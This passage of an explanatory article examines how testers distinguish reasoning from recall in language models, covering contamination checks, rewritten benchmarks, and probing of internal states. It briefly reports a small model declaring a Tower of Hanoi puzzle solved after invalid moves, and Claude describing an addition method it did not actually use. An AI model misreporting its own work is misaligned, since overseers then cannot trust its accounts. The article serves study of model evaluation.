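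When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, one pair can stay on board and ferry the others across, so the solution is long but repetitive. To complete 200 moves even 90% of the time, a model must get each move right about 99.95% of the time. Models can evidently be that reliable when the steps are simple, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) also considers how many moves are available at each point and how local their effects are.

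In a small trial, Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one isn't evidence of reasoning.

A constant error rate doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results well. At a constant rate, a model with an even chance of making its first error by move 40 would get each move right about 98.3% of the time and complete the 31 moves for 5 disks about 58% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at 5 disks. It also got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzles, perhaps having to keep track of more disks, must have made each move less reliable.

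Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the algorithm, and it made almost no difference. They see this as a further failure of reasoning. But if the models had failed because they didn't know the algorithm, supplying it should have helped. Sinha and colleagues' explanation, that the models knew what to do but couldn't keep doing it correctly, fits this result better. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the problem sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what current models can do.

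### What a missing rule would look like

When a model fails a long problem, a tester should look for a short one that needs the same rules. Slips become more likely with more steps, while a missing rule causes failure as soon as a problem requires it. For example, one hypothetical model that sets doses for the drug can combine both factors but gets each step wrong 3% of the time. Another gets single steps wrong only 1% of the time but can't combine the factors.

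| Task | Steps | Model that slips | Model that can't combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose for one patient on the drug alone | 1 | 97% | 99% |
| Dose for one patient with low clearance and the second medicine | 2 | 94% | 0% |
| Doses for ten patients on the drug alone, all correct | 10 | 74% | 90% |
| Doses for ten patients with both factors, all correct | 20 | 54% | 0% |

The model that can't combine the factors does better on ten steps than on two. A tester who looked only at long lists of ordinary patients would prefer this model, even though it would give the wrong answer for every patient with both factors.

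As with base-7 addition, the wrong answers also help distinguish slips from a wrong rule. A model that always subtracts 100 mg for the second medicine would answer 0 mg for the patient who needs 50 mg, and 50 mg for a patient at 75 mL/min, who needs 75 mg.

A record of the steps can help locate the failure. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 7 disks by a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made about 40 more invalid moves and then reported the puzzle as solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. Twenty-two correct moves would be very unlikely by chance, so the model had either a usable rule or a memorised opening. A tester could distinguish these by starting the puzzle from an unusual position. She could also correct the bad move and let the model continue.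 If it then made another 20 or 30 good moves, it probably failed because it lost track of the disks, not because it didn't know how to move them.

The same approach works for the drug. If a model gets the dose wrong for a patient with both factors, the tester can give it the formula for the drug's level in the blood and ask about several new patients. If it gets those right, it could already combine the factors but lacked information about how they interact. If it still recommends no drug for the patient at 50, the clinic should calculate these doses some other way.

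## Ruling out recall of training examples

A model could pass every test described so far by recall if its training data contained the questions and their answers. Suppose a website listed the doses for patients at 100, 75 and 50 mL/min, with and without the second medicine. A model that memorised the page would get all six doses right, and its answers would agree with one another, but it might be unable to work out the dose at 85 mL/min.

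Memorization means producing an answer by recalling training examples rather than by using a procedure that works on new cases. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or their answers. Either can occur without the other. A model may have trained on a test question and retained nothing of it, or it may have memorized the solution to a very similar question that isn't in the test. Developers rarely publish their training data, so testers usually have to look for signs of recall in the model's behavior.

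### Looking for traces of the text

The most direct check is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it completes it word for word. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends". If a model continues with "twice a week" and then the question of how many pages he writes a year, the problem was probably in its training data. A tester would want several such matches, because some endings are easy to guess.

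A failure to continue the text is much weaker evidence. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite research in which models needed more than 100 exact repetitions of a text before they could reliably recall it. A model may also remember that the answer is 624 without remembering the wording, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce documents.

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues used a less demanding test, in which the model only has to recognise the text. They gave models a sentence from a medical abstract along with paraphrases of it, and asked which best answered a question. The sentences were in the Pile, a public collection of text on which six of the seven models had trained. Those six chose the original 24.8% of the time, about the 25% expected by chance. So either the models had retained none of the wording or the test failed to detect what they had retained. These models had also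 done little better than guessing at sorting causal claims, so they may have been unable to do this task.

Statistical tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. Training on a text tends to raise these, so an unusually high probability is a possible sign of contamination. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) calculated

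(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where c is the number of characters in a question, and p is the probability the model gives to each piece of text after reading the pieces before it. Dividing by c makes the figure comparable between models that split text differently. Models that gave GSM8K questions a higher probability also tended to lose more accuracy on newly written questions, with a correlation of 0.36.

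But the measure poorly predicted how many points individual models would lose. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest figure and its chat version had the highest, although both lost only 2 to 3 points on the new questions. Math-Shepherd, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, had a fairly low figure and lost 7.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training may have revealed the right reasoning steps without including the questions themselves. The Llemma models, whose public training data includes a few GSM8K questions, had high figures and lost almost nothing.

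### Writing the test again

A tester who writes new, equally hard questions doesn't need to detect the old ones in the training data. If a model's score on the old test depends on recall, the model should do worse on the new one. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 questions. They hired people to write 2,108 new problems without help from language models, then discarded those that failed a check or had answers of the wrong size. The remaining 1,205 make up GSM1k.

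The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the researchers checked this in several ways. When people saw four old questions and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets.

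Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, scored consistently lower on the new questions, by up to 8 points. The strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Phi-2, for example, fell by about 6 points but still solved just over half of GSM1k.

### How sure we can be of a drop

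Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.2% on the old test and 69.0% on the new one. Both scores come from a limited number of questions, so part of the 6.2-point drop could be luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here that is

√(0.752 × 0.248/1,319 + 0.690 × 0.310/1,205) ≈ 0.018

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either side of the difference, so the drop is plausibly between 2.7 and 9.7 points. Zero lies outside this interval, so the drop is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions.

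Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models using a prompt with worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format. The intervals in this table are calculated from their published scores using the formula above.

| Model | Prompt | Old test | New test | Drop | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Standard | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 4.0 to 10.4 |
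| Math-Shepherd | Alternative | 82.0% | 74.6% | 7.4 | 4.2 to 10.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Standard | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.7 to 9.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alternative | 77.4% | 75.1% | 2.3 | −1.0 to 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.8 to 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | Alternative | 91.3% | 92.5% | −1.2 | −3.3 to 0.9 |

Math-Shepherd's drop persists under the alternative prompt, while Llama's mostly disappears. The automatic marking counted correct answers in the wrong format as wrong, which can distort scores badly. One DeepSeek mathematics model scored 18.7% on the old test with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative.

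If there were no real differences, we would expect only one or two of the 63 models to do significantly worse on the new questions by chance, at the usual 5% level, but 17 did with the standard prompt. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did a little better on the new questions, as the human solvers had, whereas slightly harder questions would have lowered all the models' scores.

A small drop doesn't show that a model memorised little. Suppose a model can solve a share s of questions without recall, and has memorised a share k of the old test, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its old score is k + (1 − k)s and its new score is s, so

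drop = k(1 − s)

For Math-Shepherd, k would be 0.072 ÷ 0.246, or about 29%. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new questions, so recall could add little to its score. With the standard prompt, the top of its interval is a drop of 2.2 points, which means it could have memorised 31% of the old test. A fresh test therefore measures how much recall inflated the old score, but it is a poor way to tell whether a strong model saw the questions.

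Zhang and colleagues make a related argument from Mistral Large, the only Mistral model in the study with no sign of a drop on the new problems. Its developer is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They think the model had more likely become good enough to solve the new problems even if it had trained on the test.

A large drop doesn't prove contamination either. Developers may have trained a model on questions very similar to GSM8K's, or chosen which version to release by its GSM8K score. *ConStat* (2024), which presents a method for inferring contamination from performance, deliberately trained some models on GSM8K. Such models are useful because we know in advance that they are contaminated.

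### New names and numbers

Writing 1,205 problems by hand takes a lot of work. An easier method is to turn an old question into a template and have a computer fill in new names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

Most models did better on the original questions than on the typical new set. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the new sets. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, scored around 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. For GPT-4o, though, the drop from the original questions to the new ones was negligible.

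Much of the variation is what anyone should expect from sets of 100 questions, as ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new questions. If each answer had an independent 82.1% chance of being right, its scores on different sets would have a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.821 × 0.179) ≈ 3.8 questions

The best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 17 points, so the 15-point spread is no evidence of fragile reasoning.

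The new questions may also have been harder. In one of the originals, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the other 14 are bouncy balls. The template for new versions sets the number of balls between 85 and 200 and the total between 100 and 500, so it can't generate the original question. Models make more mistakes with larger numbers. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the benchmark, though the estimate covers only this one template.

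Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new questions generally used larger numbers. They retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. The size of the numbers accounted for four of the eight. In five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompts, two of which asked for a program instead of a worked answer.

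These objections undermine the general claim about language models, but they don't show that the other 12 models had no drop. With only 100 original questions, a real loss of a few points can easily be too small to detect. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) usefully separated logical errors, made in planning a solution, from arithmetic errors on GSM8K questions with changed numbers. The rate of logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 for Mistral 7B and only about 1 for GPT-4o, and it fell by 2 for two other small models. If recall affected these results, its effect varied widely between models.

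### A clause that doesn't matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy, up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant clause to the questions. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

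In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reported a similar test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with irrelevant clauses weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. At first, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in the earlier study. But many of the added clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be irrelevant, and with those clauses the models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points.

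This is good evidence that current models can ignore a clause that clearly doesn't matter. With 117 questions and a score near 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the test could miss a small loss but not one of 30 points. The filtering is a weakness, because GPT-5.5 may tend to be confused by the same clauses as the other models, in which case it removed the questions most likely to expose the problem. A second model that checked the clauses kept 36% of them rather than 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero.

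The kiwi question seems a fair test, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. Someone might wonder why the question mentions size, but she should still include the five small ones in the total.

### Small edits that change the method

A model that has memorised a method will still get the right answer when only the numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore edits problems so that the original method no longer works. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), *MATH-Perturb* starts from the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions, and makes both a simple and a hard edit.

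The drug can illustrate the difference. The original question might say that a patient's clearance stays at 50 mL/min and ask how much of the drug she needs over ten days. The answer is 2 × 50 × 10 = 1,000 mg. A simple edit changes the clearance to 60, and the same method gives 1,200 mg. A hard edit says that her clearance is 50 on the first day and falls by 1 each day. Now the solver has to add up ten different doses:

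2 × (50 + 49 + … + 41) = 910 mg

A model that applies the memorised method will answer 1,000 mg. One that adds carelessly might answer 900 or 912.

Hard edits, like replaced rules, can make a problem harder for everyone, so the tester should check how many of the wrong answers match what the old method would give, as with the base-10 answers to base-7 sums. She could also write an unrelated problem that needs the new method. If a model can solve that problem but still answers 1,000 mg to the edited question, it probably failed because the question looked familiar.

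### Recall and skill in the same model

The logic puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) involve knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "We are both knights." Whether Ann's statement is true or false, exactly one of them is a knight. Bob's statement is therefore false, so he is the knave and Ann is the knight. If Bob instead says, "We are not both knights," his statement is true, so he is the knight and Ann is the knave. The two puzzles differ by only one word, but a model that answers the second by recalling the answer to the first will get both people wrong.

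Without special training, none of the 17 models except o1 solved more than 70% of the puzzles with two people or more than 11% of those with eight. The researchers then trained models on the puzzles and tested them on altered versions and on new ones. The models showed stronger signs of memorization when an edit changed the logic than when it only changed the wording. But as the models memorized more puzzles, they also became better at solving unfamiliar ones.

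This fits Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a model may do some reasoning and some reciting. A person who knows an old riddle may blurt out the usual answer without noticing a changed word, even though she could easily solve the new version. If a model fails an altered puzzle, a tester should therefore give it some new puzzles of the same size before concluding that it can't reason.

### Questions from after training ended

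A model can't recall a question that was written after its training. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues compared medical sentences from the Pile with sentences from abstracts published after 2024, too late for the models to have seen them. If familiarity made answers more accurate or more consistent, the models should have done better on the older sentences.

For the models trained on the Pile, accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between the two sets, and agreement across paraphrases was about the same. This suggests that having seen a sentence didn't make the models consistent about it. But there was little consistency to explain, because their probabilities for the possible answers were only weakly correlated from one paraphrase to another. The models were also mostly guessing, so the result shows very little about models that can do the task.

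Recently written questions can also repeat older material. An abstract from 2025 may report the same finding as one from 2015, and a model could recognise the finding. Questions also stop being new once they are released or leaked. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, so a model that began training after that may have been trained on all of it. They had to send questions to the companies' servers to test commercial models, so they held some back in case the others leaked.

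A clinic can avoid most of this problem by writing its own questions and keeping them private. It could invent a drug with an unfamiliar name and a dose of 1.7 mg per mL/min of clearance, state that rule in the prompt, and ask for the doses at clearances such as 73 and 88 mL/min. A model can't recall those doses, though it may well have learned the general method from real drugs.

### Problems that nobody had solved

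An open problem is the extreme case of a new question, because no training text contains a known answer. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes one that computer scientists had worked on for decades. Given a network of points and a weight for each possible link, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points. The question was how quickly a computer can always find one without making random choices.

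The best method for finding a minimum spanning tree without random choices took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) is a function that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. Another method took time proportional to n but relied on random choices. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which gives a method that takes time proportional to n without random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the result, then simplify and clarify it.

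This rules out recall of a finished solution, as does the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the same month. Specialists sometimes miss an answer in an obscure paper, but that is very unlikely for a problem this well known. Language models can therefore do more than repeat solutions from their training data.

Ruling out recall of a whole training example doesn't rule out recall of its parts. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, October 2026) discusses an OpenAI result about colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that this takes at least five colours, and the new proof shows that it takes at least six. Gasarch had expected a clever search for a larger version of the earlier proof. Instead, the proof uses measurable colourings, roughly those in which each colour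 covers a region with a well-defined area. Mathematicians had already studied these, but the proof introduces a weaker version of the idea and uses it to reach a conclusion about all colourings.

Human mathematicians also build proofs from published ideas, so the model's use of them is no reason to discount the achievement. It is strong evidence that the model can combine known ideas in new ways, and evidence of more than that if the weaker notion is as new as Gasarch thinks. But it shows only that the model could do this for one problem.

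Solving an open problem doesn't show how evenly the ability extends, because people hear about these problems after a model has solved them. Suppose a model had a 1 in 500 chance of solving each open problem and tried 500 of them. It would solve at least one about 63% of the time, and that success would be as real as one from a model that solved half of them. To tell these models apart, we would need to know how many problems each had tried.

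Ability can also be uneven on much easier questions. Mila's *Kosei Uemura* page describes MGSM-Pro, a test that applies the template method to school mathematics in nine languages. In many of the languages with little training text, accuracy fell sharply when the digits changed. A model might therefore help settle a famous problem in English and still get a simple dosing question wrong in another language. A clinic whose patients speak that language would get better evidence from a few hundred new questions in it than from the spanning tree algorithm.

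## Evidence from the model's internal workings

New questions and open problems help rule out recall, but a tester could also look inside the model to see how it produces its answers. Philosophers argued about whether the way answers are produced matters long before language models existed, using an imaginary machine that only recalls answers.

### A machine with every conversation on tape

The best-known version comes from Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He considers typed conversations that last an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. In principle, a huge team of programmers could list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible and record them all on tape.

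When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the user replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, including any what-if question. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

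Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. That process doesn't have to resemble human thinking. Block imagines Martians whose minds process information very differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

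### Why nobody could build the full table

An obvious reply is that the machine is impossible. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of 20-word strings is

10,000^20 = 10^80

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but Block cites an estimate that about 10^30 of the possible 20-word strings in English are grammatical sentences. Even if only 10^15 of those made sense, a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10^1500 ways.

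Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about what we mean by intelligence. He points out that anyone who redefines intelligence as responding sensibly without a table that grows exponentially has conceded the argument, because the new definition depends on what happens inside the machine.

Someone testing a real model only needs to consider whether a lookup table is possible in practice. A training text of 100 trillion words contains at most 10^14 strings of 20 words, or one for every 10^16 grammatical sentences of that length. A model that reliably answers new 20-word questions can't be looking them up whole.

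This rules out a full table only when the scope is wide. A table of doses for every whole-number clearance from 10 to 120 mL/min would have 111 entries and fit on a page. The same argument doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a single rule such as "if the question mentions kidney disease, halve the dose" can cover many questions. Block suggests that a machine with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people in a typed conversation. A real model might similarly use a mixture of stored answers, shortcuts and general procedures.

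### Whether the mechanism matters

Barman and colleagues define understanding as an ability and think we should judge it by performance, whatever the mechanism. They point out that teachers judge students by exams and exercises and hardly ever inspect the mechanisms in their heads. They also see no reason why different mechanisms couldn't produce understanding, so they reject the argument that a model can't understand because it only predicts the next word.

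Block could agree with most of this, given what he says about Martians. He would disagree about the machine with the tape, which would count as understanding a drug if answering every question about it were enough. This rarely affects a test in practice, because no real machine could have a tape that covers a wide scope.

Evidence about how a model works can still be useful to someone who thinks that only ability counts, because ability includes answering questions that nobody has asked. If a tester finds that a model sets doses by multiplying the clearance by 2, she has a reason to expect correct answers at 73 and 88 mL/min. If she finds that it has a separate shortcut for round numbers, she has a reason to test non-round clearances.

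### Reading and altering internal states

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often look for information in them with a probe, a small separate program that they train to predict something from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. To detect whether a patient's notes describe failing kidneys, for example, the probe would answer yes if the score is positive.

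Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable the system to behave robustly where the thing is concerned, and the state must help cause that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had as well as about the city, but it doesn't represent the ink, because its owner doesn't use that information.

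A probe tests the first two conditions, while the other two require an intervention. Suppose a tester can read a patient's clearance from the activations of two models, and both models give a dose of 200 mg when the clearance is 100. She then changes the activations to indicate a clearance of 50. If the first model now answers 100 mg, it was using those activations to set the dose. If the second still answers 200 mg, it contains the information but probably doesn't use it to answer.

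A complicated probe can mislead researchers because it may work out something from the activations that the model itself can't. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which a clever friend may follow clues that you can't, but you can surely follow any that a child can. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, although these can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

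A probe may also detect the wrong thing. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on a Llama model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, sometimes to below chance. The probes had probably learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

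Inferring the mechanism from behaviour instead is also risky. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who is asked to collect her children from school and has never travelled there from where she is. If she brings them home, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street or happened to take every correct turn. She could also have an excellent map and still come home without them because she ran into roadworks.

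### A board inside a model of Othello

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses experiments of this kind to distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, researchers found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set the pattern's strength to ten times its usual maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge.

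At the second level, a model connects facts and tracks how they change. The main example is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, each move traps some of the opponent's discs and flips them to the player's colour, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some effort. The model saw only the moves, not the board or the rules.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they were trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. When either group altered the internal record of a disc, the model gave moves that were legal only on the altered board.

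Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out all games with a particular opening, a quarter of the possible games. When tested on a set that included those games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original, so memorized games can't explain the result. But Nanda and colleagues found signs that the model relied less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler shortcuts work well enough when few empty squares are left.

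### Addition on a circle

At Beckmann and Queloz's third level, a model has a principle that connects many facts. Their main example is a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 becomes 126 − 113 = 13. There are only 113² = 12,769 sums, few enough to list in a table.

At first the model did memorise the sums it was trained on, getting them all right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it was adding. It turned each number a into an angle of 360° × a/113 and combined the angles with the usual formulas from trigonometry, such as

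cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then gave each possible answer c a score of

cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113)

and added up the scores for five different values of k. Two values are enough to illustrate why it needed more than one. For 55 + 71, the scores for three possible answers are:

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
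| 12 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

With k = 1, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbour. With k = 20, it scores much higher than its neighbour but only slightly higher than 30. Only the correct answer scores highly for both values of k.

The researchers also switched off different parts of the network during training and found that this method had formed before the model's accuracy on new sums peaked. The final rise in accuracy came as the model lost its memorised answers, and a penalty on large weights encouraged that loss. A tester who saw only the model's answers would have noticed the general method later than someone examining the network.

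### A taxi model and its map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves are weak evidence that a model has an accurate picture of its world. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, any column is legal until it is full, so a program that chose at random, without tracking the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

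Researchers trained models on routes through Manhattan, which they treated as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were varied, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always chose a legal next turn.

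The researchers then tested the model for consistency. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same directions can follow either one, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Result | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
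|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score for routes to the same place (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| Valid routes with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 0% | 51% |

One detour was usually enough to make the shortest-route model fail to complete a route. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, a route of that length has a 68% chance (0.99^38) of having none. The model completed 66% of its routes, so it can't have recovered from many of its detours.

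The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the city's street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time. They then altered the activations to put the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the right move for the new position. It never chose that move without the alteration, and chose it only 8%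 of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

The evidence that the model also represented the streets was good but less complete. In 89.2% of cases, a probe could predict which intersection a legal move would lead to. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then gave the model a move, for 76.6% of streets the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than the signal for any other.

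The errors came mainly from the model losing track of its current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in the same activations. Training included very few cases where a ride had already been long but was still far from its destination. Late in such a ride, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal only at the other intersection. This explains why its errors produced a stranger map than random errors did.

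Strengthening the correct signal after each move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so either other problems contributed to the detour failures or the repair was incomplete.

The consistency score was also misleading. In 146 pairs of routes, the activations after both routes always indicated the correct intersection, but 94 of the pairs failed the consistency test. Lengthening the continuations while keeping the routes the same lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. The model represented the two routes as leading to the same place but made errors later, in the continuations.

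The original verdict is better supported for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the one trained on varied routes. But both models had an internal compass that pointed toward the destination, which may help explain how the shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time with such a poor map.

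### Orbits without forces

The next test, in Vafa and colleagues' *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), used the orbits of planets. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers tested whether a model trained on orbits would tend toward this law when it had to extrapolate from a small amount of information. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the formula that best described its predicted forces made no physical sense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), forces failed to emerge even with as many as 20 billion pieces of training data.

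The paper compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and Newton, who explained them. A model can continue an ellipse without representing any force, as long as nothing else changes. If the star lost half its mass, someone who knew Newton's law could work out that the force on each planet would halve, while someone who had learned only the old ellipses would predict the wrong paths. So a tester could also use what-if questions to look for this gap. But the model had learned only from orbits, so the result doesn't show that language models trained on physics textbooks lack Newton's law.

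### Several methods at once

Large language models often use several mechanisms side by side, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". For example, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining one mechanism that puts the total at around 92, another that makes it end in 5, and a third that makes it end in 95.

Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported in 2025 that the model's explanation of how it did an addition problem didn't match its internal computation. Claude described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add separately. A correct description of a procedure is therefore weak evidence that the model used it, even when the answer is also correct.

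When a model uses a mix of mechanisms, they can interfere with each other as well as work together. Researchers found a circuit (a part of a network that carries out a particular computation) that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations".

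Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't tell from a model's broad success whether it relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts, and that we therefore have less reason to trust it than to trust a person who looks for such principles. This seems right about unfamiliar questions. But mixing mechanisms isn't a fault in itself, and people do it too when they check a sum by estimating its size. A tester needs to know whether the worse mechanism ever determines the answer to the questions she cares about.

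### Information the model doesn't use

A model may encode the right structure without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long sequence of these words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. As the sequence went on, the models' activations for neighbouring words became more similar, so that the activations came to mirror the grid.

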